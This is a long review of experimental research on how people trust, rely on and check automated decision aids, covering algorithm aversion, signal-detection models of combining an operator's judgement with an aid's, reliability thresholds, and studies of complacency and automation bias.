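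Madhavan and Wiegmann made the missing comparison in a second 2007 paper, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction with Decision Support Systems*. They first asked people to rate advisers from written descriptions alone. People expected automated advisers to be more reliable than human ones, whether the adviser was described as an expert or a novice. However, they trusted the automated adviser more only when both were described as novices. When both were described as experts, they trusted the human more. Expecting a machine to be more reliable evidently does not always lead people to trust it more.

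In the next experiment, participants screened 200 images of luggage for forbidden items with advice from a human or automated adviser. The adviser was described as an expert or a novice, and its advice was right either 70% or 90% of the time. According to Spain, participants with the 70% reliable machine at first followed the "expert" version more than the "novice" one. By the end they followed the "novice" more and thought it more reliable, although both had made errors at the same rate. Those with the 90% reliable machine still thought the "expert" was better.

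An expert's errors could disappoint people in the same way whether the expert is a human or a machine, so testing the schema requires a comparison with human advisers. At 70% reliability, errors reduced reliance on the expert machine relative to the expert human, as the schema predicts. Yet participants reported more trust in automated advisers than in human ones throughout. The experiment therefore supports the schema better as an explanation of how people use advice than of how much trust they report.

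Other studies also suggest that the way an aid is described affects how much people rely on it at first, but that this effect fades with experience. Spain describes an experiment by Mayer in which people managed a simulated warehouse after reading that its automation would perform well, poorly or to a normal standard. Those with higher expectations relied on it more, but the difference disappeared after the first session. In another luggage-screening study, by Merritt and Ilgen, trust depended more on how participants perceived the machine than on its actual characteristics. In Spain's own experiment, 115 participants viewed simulated radar images with an aid described as expert or novice. Those with the "expert" were more likely to report targets that were not there. None of these three studies found, as Madhavan and Wiegmann did, that the expert label eventually became a disadvantage.

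People choosing between a human and a machine do not always favour the machine at first. Pearson (2016) asked 126 people to pick the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. Trust in the tool fell as workload increased, and trust in the human rose with perceived risk. *Who's the real expert here?* used a similar task and varied how expert each adviser appeared. Participants favoured the human except when the machine seemed far more expert. They may still have expected the machine to make fewer errors, as people did in Madhavan and Wiegmann's study, but any such expectation was not enough to make them prefer it when lives were supposedly at stake.

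### Recovery after a poor start

The schema implies that trust should be slow to return, since operators remember the errors that broke it. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), tested what happens when a poor aid improves. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was hard because the colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49 and the image lasted 1.2 seconds. An aid offered a recommendation beforehand. For 53 participants, the aid improved over 300 trials from 50% correct, which is chance level, to 100%. For another 45, it deteriorated from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

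Trust declined in both groups. People whose aid had become perfect trusted it less than they had when it was no better than guessing. In a second experiment, 49 people began with an aid that was 70% reliable and became perfect by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is difficult to restore after a very poor start, and recommend that designers wait to release an aid that is expected to improve until it is reasonably reliable.

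Their recommendation is sensible, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether people expect perfection. Participants received no feedback, and the colours were so evenly balanced that they could seldom have been sure the aid was wrong. During the first block, people with the 70% reliable aid trusted it less than people with the 50% reliable aid trusted theirs, so a worse first impression cannot fully explain why trust later rose in one group and fell in the other. The two groups also came from separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned between them.

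In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the first experiment with 80 people, but had them answer before seeing the aid's recommendation, which let the researchers count how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. This time reported trust did not change detectably in either group. Switching increased slightly as the aid improved and decreased slightly as it deteriorated. Neither trend was statistically reliable alone, but the difference between them was. Final answers also became more accurate as the aid improved, but this would have happened even if people had switched at a constant rate, because more of the switches would have been to correct answers.

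Lack of feedback does not fully explain these results. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation* (2025), participants learned immediately how they had done on each trial. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust did not track later changes in reliability. This fits poorly with the schema, which predicts that trust will fall steeply when a previously perfect aid begins to make errors that people can detect.

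Trust can recover much faster in other settings. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), a study of automated driving, trust fell after the automation failed but was rising again ten seconds after a second failure ended. A driver can see continuously that the car is holding its lane, whereas the user of a diagnostic aid may wait a long time for proof that it is right. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition Technology* (2026) cites earlier work showing that failures affect trust more than successes do, and that trust settles as people become familiar with a system. If trust settles early, it will rise little when an aid later improves. Both tendencies may also apply to trust in people, and none of these studies of recovery compared the aid with a human adviser whose performance changed in the same way.

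### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on forecasting does include such comparisons, and it has produced two findings that seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported the first in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five experiments, people made predictions, such as estimating how well business students had done from their applications. A statistical model made the same predictions and was generally more accurate. Participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who had made the same mistake.

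Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one of their experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but some believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured its influence as follows:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

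Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, receives advice of 170 and changes their guess to 159 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which is a weight on advice of 0.45. This was the average for people who believed the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 for those who believed it came from other people. People also relied more on algorithms in several other tasks, including forecasting world events and the popularity of songs.

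The perfect-automation schema can explain both results. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the aversion in Dietvorst's experiments appeared mainly among people who had. Dzindolet's group found the same pattern of high expectations followed by a sharp loss of confidence with the soldier slides. Nass's view fits these results less well, since people were more willing to take advice from an untested algorithm than from other people, and less forgiving of the algorithm once it had made mistakes.

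People may lose confidence in a machine after an error because they doubt it will improve, rather than because they expect perfection. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a reason to treat the same error differently in a person and a program, because a person may correct it, while a fixed program will repeat it whenever the same conditions recur. It would still be unreasonable to choose the person after seeing that the model had the better record, unless one expected the person to improve enough to catch up. That choice would rest on a mistake about how the forecasters will perform in future, and designers could address it by showing operators whether an aid's errors recur.

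The two papers also differ in whom people compared with the algorithm. Dietvorst's participants often chose between the model and themselves, whereas Logg's main comparison was between an algorithm and other people. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues let participants choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. These professionals had not seen the algorithm fail, so disappointment cannot explain their reluctance. Confidence in their own judgement is a more likely reason, and operators of diagnostic aids are usually professionals too.

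## The view that reliance is a weighing of evidence

Some researchers think that reliance is only a weighing of evidence. On their account, the operator and the aid each judge the same case, either can be wrong, and the operator has to combine the two judgements. Reliance is the weight the operator gives to the aid's judgement. An expert who discounts an algorithm's advice, for example, is giving one source of evidence less weight than another. Over-reliance means giving the aid's judgement more weight than would produce the most correct answers, and under-use means giving it less, so researchers can define both without referring to the operator's attitudes.

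### Signal detection theory

The account uses signal detection theory, a mathematical description of how people distinguish two kinds of event, called signal and noise, when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an observer has to decide whether an image made of coloured dots is mostly orange (signal) or mostly blue (noise). Each image gives the observer an impression of how orange it is, but these impressions vary even among images of the same kind, so a mostly blue image sometimes looks more orange than a mostly orange one. The theory usually assumes that the impressions from each kind of image follow a bell curve, and that the two curves overlap and have the same width.

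Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the observer is guessing, and at 5 they are almost always right. The criterion, c, is the impression at which the observer switches from answering "blue" to "orange", measured from the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the observer answers "orange" readily, and a positive c means they need stronger evidence to do so.

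Nobody can see an impression, but researchers can work out both quantities from the hit rate (the share of signals that the observer reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of noise cases that the observer reports as signals):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.84) is about 1. An observer with 69% hits and 31% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. One with 84% hits and 50% false alarms also has a d′ of 1, but a c of −0.5. The two observers are equally good at telling the images apart, but the second is more willing to say "orange". If half the images are orange, the first is right 69% of the time and the second 67%.

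### How an aid should move the criterion

Robinson and Sorkin applied this theory to diagnostic aids in 1985. In their contingent-criterion model, the aid reports first, and the operator then looks at the evidence with a criterion that depends on the report. The criterion is low after a "yes" from the aid and high after a "no". The team's hit rate combines the signals that the aid catches with those that it misses:

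team hit rate = Hₐ × H(after "yes") + (1 − Hₐ) × H(after "no")

Hₐ is the aid's hit rate, and the other two terms are the operator's hit rates with each criterion. The same formula with false-alarm rates in place of hit rates gives the team's false-alarm rate.

The ideal criterion follows from the aid's predictive value. Let p be the probability of a signal given what the aid has just reported. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should answer "signal" only when their own evidence favours a signal by a ratio of more than

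β = (1 − p) ÷ p

In the earlier example of an aid that monitors 1,000 cases, 50 of them faults, an operator without the aid should require evidence favoring a fault by more than 19 to 1 (950 ÷ 50) before reporting one. An alarm lowers this ratio to 2.1 to 1 (95 ÷ 45), and silence raises it to 171 to 1 (855 ÷ 5). So even after an alarm, an operator with no evidence either way should answer "no fault". If missing a fault is ten times as bad as a false report, all three ratios fall to a tenth. After an alarm, the operator should then report a fault unless their own evidence favors "no fault" by about 5 to 1 or more.

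To find where the criterion should lie on the scale of impressions, researchers divide the natural logarithm of β by the operator's sensitivity, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a study of aid use, sets out:

c = ln β ÷ d′

The division by d′ means that an operator who is worse at the task should move the criterion further, because their own evidence is weak and should seldom outweigh a good aid.

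### When ideal use looks like obedience

Suppose half of all cases are signals, an operator with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time when working alone, and an aid that answers only "yes" or "no" is right 93% of the time. After a "yes", the probability of a signal, p, is 0.93, so β is 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.075 and the ideal criterion is −2.59 (after a "no", it is +2.59). The operator should therefore overrule a "yes" only when the case looks more like noise than 98% of noise cases do.

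This happens about twice in 1,000 cases. The team is right 93.04% of the time, compared with 93% if the operator always copies the aid. No other way of using these yes/no answers would produce more correct decisions, but an observer might call this over-reliance because the operator almost never questions the aid.

The ideal operator here errs on 98% of the cases the aid gets wrong and on 0.1% of the cases it gets right. Ideal use would therefore count as extreme misuse under the measure that Dzindolet's group used with their soldier slides.

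Obeying the aid is close to ideal only because the operator is so much less accurate. If the operator were also right 93% of the time alone, and their errors were independent of the aid's, they should overrule it in about 6% of cases. They would then catch almost three quarters of its errors, and the team would be right 97% of the time. This gain depends on independence, because an operator who makes the same mistakes as the aid cannot correct them.

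### Other ways to combine two judgements

Bartlett and McCarley collected seven rules that an operator might follow, some from research on how pairs of people make joint decisions. The table shows the result of each rule for the operator and aid in the example. Hₒ and Hₐ are the hit rates of the operator and the aid, and R is the aid's overall accuracy. Where a formula contains hit rates, replacing them with false-alarm rates gives the team's false-alarm rate.

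| Rule | Formula | Team d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimal weighting** | d′ = √(d′ₒ² + d′ₐ²) | 3.12 | 94% |
| **Ideal contingent criterion** | as above | 2.96 | 93% |
| **Best decides** | d′ = the larger of d′ₒ and d′ₐ | 2.95 | 93% |
| **Uniform weighting** | d′ = (d′ₒ + d′ₐ) ÷ √2 | 2.79 | 92% |
| **Probability matching** | R × Hₐ + (1 − R) × Hₒ | 2.72 | 91% |
| **"Yes" if either says so** | 1 − (1 − Hₒ)(1 − Hₐ) | 2.39 | 81% |
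| **Coin flip** | ½ (Hₒ + Hₐ) | 1.76 | 81% |

Optimal weighting is the best that any team can do if its members' errors are independent. The aid must report how strong its evidence is, and the operator must average that with their own impression, weighting each in proportion to the sensitivity of its source. In the example, the aid's evidence should count about three times as much as the operator's. Uniform weighting counts both equally, so the team in this example does worse than if the operator relied on the aid alone.

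An operator who follows the best-decides rule works out whether they or the aid is better at the task and always accepts the better one's answer. In probability matching, the operator accepts the aid's answer on a random 93% of cases, matching the aid's accuracy, and uses their own answer on the rest. Under the coin-flip rule, the operator settles each disagreement at random. An operator who answers "yes" whenever they or the aid would say "yes" is as accurate in this example as one who flips a coin, but makes very different errors, with 98% hits and 36% false alarms.

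When people have to guess which of two outcomes will occur, they often use probability matching. If one outcome occurs 80% of the time, they tend to choose it on about 80% of trials instead of every time. Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995 that people respond to alarms in a similar way.

### What people did with a 93% reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested the seven rules in three experiments with 113 people. Participants imagined they were geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral by colour. Each dot in an image had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 after seeing an aid's verdict. They had read that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer was correct.

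Participants were right about 84% of the time alone, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2, and about 90% of the time with the aid. They would have done better by copying the aid. Ideal use of its yes/no verdicts would have brought them to about 95%, according to the formulas above.

In two of the experiments, the aid also reported the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". Participants could have used these numbers to weight the evidence optimally and reach an accuracy of about 96%, but they did no better with the numbers than without them. Points for correct answers and deductions for errors made no clear difference either.

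Bartlett and McCarley considered whether the calculation was too hard. To weight the evidence optimally, people must know how reliable their own impressions and the aid's are, and compute a weighted average on every trial. But equal weights would have worked almost as well in this task, and accepting the aid's answer when its number was high might have too. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have ignored the numbers to save effort. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), describes further experiments that presented the aid's evidence as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or words. Participants used the aid inefficiently in every format.

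#### The strategy behind the result

Of the seven rules, probability matching came closest to predicting participants' sensitivity with the aid, but they did not move their criterion as matching would require. Their average criterion was −0.54 after the aid answered "orange" and 0.60 after it answered "blue". The ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19, so participants moved their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

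Measuring sensitivity alone could not have revealed this, because different strategies can produce the same accuracy. In the example, the operator with a d′ of 1 would be right 91% of the time whether they shifted the criterion half as far as they should or matched probabilities.

Two models with adjustable parameters fitted the data about equally well. One was the contingent-criterion model, with the operator shifting the criterion too little. In the other, the operator defers to the aid completely on some fraction of trials and ignores it on the rest. This second model fitted only if the fractions were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across participants, as if they had no common tendency. Bartlett and McCarley thought this unlikely and preferred the first model. That model was also consistent with earlier findings that people adjust their criterion too little when signals become more common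 or the penalty for one kind of error rises.

The criterion-shift model predicts that people overrule an aid mainly when their own impression is strong, while the random-deferral model predicts that the strength of their impression does not matter. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, therefore compared easier and harder versions of a task in which participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present. A mixture of the two models fitted best, with people choosing at random on each trial whether to shift their criterion or defer to the aid. If so, people are inefficient in more than one way, and a remedy for small criterion shifts would not necessarily stop them from deferring at random. *Do people use all information when making decision*, by Kneeland and Houpt (2021), also raises the possibility that people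 alternate between an aid and their own evidence when decisions are hurried.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) used a task closer to professional work than the coloured dots. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife with the help of another 93% reliable aid. Three experiments varied when the aid's verdict appeared, how certain participants were about what the target would look like, and how common targets were. Performance was similar in all three and closest to the coin-flip rule, so people used the aid less efficiently in the more realistic task. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants who saw the verdict of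 face recognition software also did consistently worse than the software did alone.

### Better aids and harder tasks

People rely more on better aids. Schuler and Yang, in *Human operators’ blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, combined eight works in which participants had another task to do at the same time. For every 10-point rise in an aid's positive predictive value, participants acted on its alarms without checking them about 8 points more often. The corresponding figure for silences was about 9 points. Schuler and Yang note that this gradual rise is consistent with probability matching. The rise does not establish that individuals match, because the same average would appear if each person switched from never following the aid to always following it, but at different levels of reliability. Where participants could check, a low rate of following without checking may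 also reflect caution rather than rejection of the aid.

Reliance may not rise enough as an aid becomes more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two more reliable aids improved performance. Compared with the ideal, however, people used the 60% aid almost perfectly and the other two inefficiently.

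The formula for the ideal criterion helps to explain this. For an operator with a d′ of 2, the criterion should move by 0.20 for a 60% aid, 0.87 for an 85% aid and 1.59 for a 96% aid. An operator who barely responds to any aid will therefore be close to ideal with the 60% aid but far from it with the 96% aid. Ignoring the 60% aid also loses little, because ideal use would raise this operator's accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Near-perfect use of a poor aid is therefore not a sign that an operator judges aids well.

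The result also counts against probability matching as a general strategy. An operator who was right 84% of the time alone, and who accepted a 60%-accurate aid's answers on 60% of trials, would fall to about 70% accuracy. People whose performance stayed near the ideal therefore cannot have been probability matching.

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 participants. Performance with the aid always fell short of the ideal, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The shortfall reduced accuracy substantially. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues conclude that people do not increase their dependence enough as aids improve or tasks get harder.

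A fixed habit can produce the effect of difficulty. Suppose an operator moves the criterion by 0.57, the average shift in Bartlett and McCarley's first three experiments, after every report from a 93% reliable aid. On a fairly easy task (d′ = 2), this operator is right 92% of the time, compared with an ideal of 95%. On a hard task (d′ = 1), the same shift gives 83%, compared with an ideal of 93%. The operator falls further short of the ideal on the hard task without having become more suspicious of the aid.

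These findings fit poorly with the idea that people under-use aids because errors violate an expectation of perfection. The most reliable aids make the fewest errors, so they should disappoint users least, yet their users fall furthest below the ideal. Proponents of the perfect-automation schema could reply that rare errors are more shocking than common ones, but that would not explain why the shortfall also grows when the aid stays the same and the task becomes harder.

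### The 70% estimate

Designers want to know how often an aid must be right to be worth installing. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is more likely to harm performance than to help it, and their estimate became widely known.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the 70% figure in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid and could always see the raw data. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened it, and zero otherwise. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability,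 with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They excluded studies without a proper comparison group and measured the size of each effect instead of only its significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point. The studies support the claim that better aids help more, but they do not establish precisely how good an aid must be to help.

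Reliability depends on what researchers count. Rein and colleagues evaluated software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. For one region, its best result was 96% correct, far above the 70% line, when they counted every case in which it correctly gave no warning about two aircraft that passed within a generous distance of each other without a conflict. When they left those cases out, its best result was 19%, far below the line.

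The weighing account gives a further reason to doubt that one minimum applies to everyone. An aid provides useful evidence if it does better than chance and its errors are independent of the operator's. An operator who gives that evidence the right weight cannot lose accuracy by having the aid, though reading it may take time and attention. With the right weight, the 60% aid would raise the accuracy of an operator with a d′ of 1 from 69% to nearly 71%.

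A poor aid does harm when operators give it too much weight. If they defer to it on a fixed share of trials regardless of their own evidence, it helps only when it is more accurate than they are. That threshold might be 70% for a novice at a hard task and 95% for an expert. Rein and colleagues similarly suggest that experienced controllers might do worse with an aid that is 80% or 90% reliable because they already perform so well. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* puts the threshold at about 75% and warns that people may go on depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it. Under-use is therefore not universal, though it is the usual finding in the experiments by McCarley's group.

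### What is left for trust to explain

The claim that trust guides reliance would be circular if trust were simply the weight an operator gives to an aid. Lee and See avoid this by treating trust as an attitude that influences the weight. Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence closely resembles the best-decides rule, one of the seven rules. An operator who uses automation whenever they trust it more than themselves is following that rule if their trust and self-confidence are both accurate. This policy is sensible for a pump that either a person or a machine must run. A diagnostic aid, however, allows the operator to combine both judgements, and the best-decides rule uses only one of them. If the operator and the aid are each right 93% of the time, the rule leaves the team at 93%, when ideal use would reach 97%. Perfect calibration is therefore not enough for good reliance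 on a diagnostic aid, because the operator must also know what to do when the aid disagrees with them.

Trust may also be a by-product of an operator's estimate of how often an aid is right. The operator may learn this from experience or instruction, and the estimate may produce both a feeling of trust and a larger shift in criterion. The feeling would then accompany reliance without influencing it. The study by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang fits this explanation poorly, because participants' estimates of an aid's reliability differed from how often they agreed with it. Something besides the estimate must have affected their agreement, though it may have been a habit of matching rather than an attitude.

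Bartlett and McCarley's participants had read that the aid was 93% reliable and saw the outcome of every trial, yet they still gave it too little weight. A defender of the trust view could attribute this shortfall to distrust, but it could also reflect a general tendency to adjust too little. People also shift their criterion too little in response to how common signals are and the consequences of errors, where there may be no machine to distrust. If this tendency explains the average shortfall, raising trust would be an indirect remedy.

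Trust has a better chance of explaining why people differ. In the model with random deference, participants with the same aid and instructions ranged from almost never deferring to almost always deferring. Neither the aid's predictive value nor a sluggishness common to everyone can explain that range, but differences in skill, effort, self-confidence or trust could. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure each participant's sensitivity without the aid, ask participants how accurate they think they and the aid are, and then test whether reported trust still predicts how far participants shift their criterion.

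## The view that over-reliance is a matter of attention

The weighing account assumes that operators have looked at the evidence and only need to give it the right weight. This is a safe assumption when participants have a single image to judge and nothing else to do. Nurses, pilots and control-room staff have other work, and the reading that would show a diagnosis is wrong may be on a screen they have to open. Operators who never open it follow the aid completely, however much weight they would have given the reading.

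In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention plays a central part in both. Psychologists had studied complacency mainly in people who monitor automated systems, and automation bias mainly in people who receive advice from them. Operators shift their attention away from the raw data that an aid is interpreting, especially when other tasks compete for it. Trust makes this shift more likely, as do a heavy workload and an aid that has been consistently reliable. Trust therefore affects reliance largely by changing how much operators look at the raw data.

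### From uneventful experience to a missed failure

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how operators come to check an aid less. An operator with a new aid checks its diagnoses and finds them correct. As trust rises, checking begins to seem like wasted effort, and the operator does less of it. The aid is right again, so the operator has saved effort without harm, which encourages them to skip more checks. With a very reliable aid, this can continue for a long time, until the aid gives a wrong diagnosis and the operator does not look at the reading that contradicts it.

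If the operator discovers the error, they trust the aid less and start checking it again. Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success, and their second experiment supported this.

Checking an aid less often as it proves reliable can also be sensible learning. But an operator who skips a check and sees no harm has learned less than one who checked and found the aid right, because a wrong diagnosis may cause harm later or out of sight. Operators who treat the two experiences as equally reassuring will become too confident in the aid.

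*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) uses a more general model of where people look. The chance that an operator looks at a display rises with how conspicuous it is, how likely it is to show something new and how much the information matters, and falls with the effort of getting to it. A reliable aid makes new information on the raw-data display unlikely, and a display that takes several clicks to open adds effort. Both make operators look less often, even if their feelings about the aid stay the same.

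### Monitoring while doing other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In a simple flight simulator, their participants used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, controlled pumps to manage its fuel, and watched four engine gauges for malfunctions. Automation corrected most of the malfunctions, and participants had to correct the rest. The automation always corrected 87.5% of malfunctions for one group and 56.25% for another, and it alternated between these levels every ten minutes for a third. Participants detected fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

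Trust alone does not easily explain that last result, because trust in a constantly reliable system should have made people careless in the single task too. Lee and See's model can accommodate the result, since they list workload among the influences on reliance. But on that account, the amount of competing work decided whether trust did any harm.

The term "automation bias" comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied people receiving automated advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 other events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and recommended the wrong response to another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other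 instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid. It prompted them correctly about 94% of the time, but they estimated its reliability at about 81%. If over-reliance came from overestimating an aid, they should have relied on it too little, though they gave their estimates at the end and may have trusted it more earlier on. Attention explains the missed events more easily, since prompts let students stop scanning the gauges and return to the joystick. Yet students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, so it is unclear what they did with the attention they saved.

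Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. They made 11 more correct responses than the others on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed.

Skitka considered two reasons why people may follow a wrong recommendation: they do not look for other information, or they notice it but discount it in favour of the aid. The students' responses do not show which explanation is correct, because a student who never looked at the gauge would have pressed the same button as one who saw it and discounted it.

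### Counting the checks

Researchers can observe the difference in a simulation called AutoCAMS. Participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule, which controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something breaks, an aid diagnoses the fault, and the participant decides whether to order the repair it implies. Meanwhile, they must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. Verifying a diagnosis takes two to four readings, each hidden until the participant clicks on it and then shown for ten seconds. Researchers can therefore compare the readings a participant opened before accepting the diagnosis with those needed to verify it. For the hardest faults, the participant must also try out control actions and watch the effect.

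Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used AutoCAMS in 2008 to test a form of training. Some trainees experienced failures of the aid during practice, while others were only told that it could fail. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants later followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 75% in a related study by the same group. Those who did so had generally been accepting diagnoses without checking them properly, and only a minority of people who had checked everything necessary made the error. The tendency to accept diagnoses without proper checks was stronger among trainees who had never seen the aid fail. This fits the idea that one visible failure can reverse a decline in checking, and trainers can safely arrange such a failure during practice.

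The 2012 experiments complicated this view. In the first, 56 engineering students in four groups of 14 spent nine hours over two days with AutoCAMS. One group diagnosed and managed every fault themselves. The second used an aid that named the fault, the third used one that also listed the right actions, and the fourth used one that carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The experimenters warned the students to check each diagnosis. The aids then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the 19th wrongly.

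While the aids were right, students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed. The share fell from 98% for the simplest faults to 91% for the most complex, which took more work to check. Similarly, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier work which found that people are more likely to trust an aid too much when its output is harder to verify. That earlier work also found automation bias in people with only one task, and linked the bias more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks. Competing tasks may therefore matter mainly because they add to mental load.

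Despite all this checking, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had left out at least one necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

#### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues doubt that these 11 students saw the contradiction, weighed the evidence and sided with the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid's diagnoses were correct. Students who followed the aid went through the readings at their usual pace, as though they had noticed nothing odd. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. The students were still checking the readings, but without paying attention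 to them.

This explanation is plausible, but the timings don't establish it. Before the wrong diagnosis, the two groups had spent equally long on each reading. Operators may have taken longer because they had already noticed a contradiction, in which case the extra time does not explain why some noticed it and others did not.

The second experiment addressed the question more directly, with another 88 engineering students using the most automated of the three aids. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. A student who accepted the diagnosis might have opened too few readings, opened the right ones but been unable to report what they showed, or followed the aid despite being able to report the contradiction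 correctly. Manzey and colleagues conclude that people follow wrong advice in all three ways.

Only students who could report the contradiction had weighed the evidence and preferred the aid. The others lacked some of the evidence because they had not opened it or had not taken it in. A few may have noticed it and then forgotten, although the questions came immediately. Requiring clinicians to open the chart before accepting an alert would help people who do not look, but it could do little for people who look without taking anything in. Teaching people how much weight to give an aid would help neither group.

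### When rare checking makes sense

AutoCAMS students with an aid correctly diagnosed about 98% of the 19 faults, compared with about 91% for those without one. This raises the question of whether the students with an aid checked too little or were merely unlucky the one time it was wrong.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures cannot prove complacency, because an operator who divides their attention in the best possible way will still miss some. To prove it, a researcher must set a standard for how often the operator should look and show that they looked less often than that.

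A simple standard compares the cost of a check with the loss that it prevents. If c is the cost of checking one diagnosis, q the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, and L the loss from acting on it, checking is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c

Suppose that a check takes 20 seconds and always reveals an error, and that acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes 30 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if the aid is wrong more than 1.1% of the time (20 ÷ 1,800). For 1,000 diagnoses, the costs are as follows:

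| Aid's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses | Time lost by checking all | Time lost by checking none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 50 | 5.6 hours | 25 hours |
| **99.5%** | 5 | 5.6 hours | 2.5 hours |

With the better aid, the operator should check nothing, and will therefore miss all five errors. A researcher who counted only missed errors would call this complacency. If a wrong diagnosis wasted three hours instead of 30 minutes, checking nothing would waste 15 hours, and the same operator should check everything. If inattention means that a check reveals only half of the errors, checking is worthwhile only when the aid is wrong more than 2.2% of the time, and an operator who no longer takes in the readings has no reason to open them.

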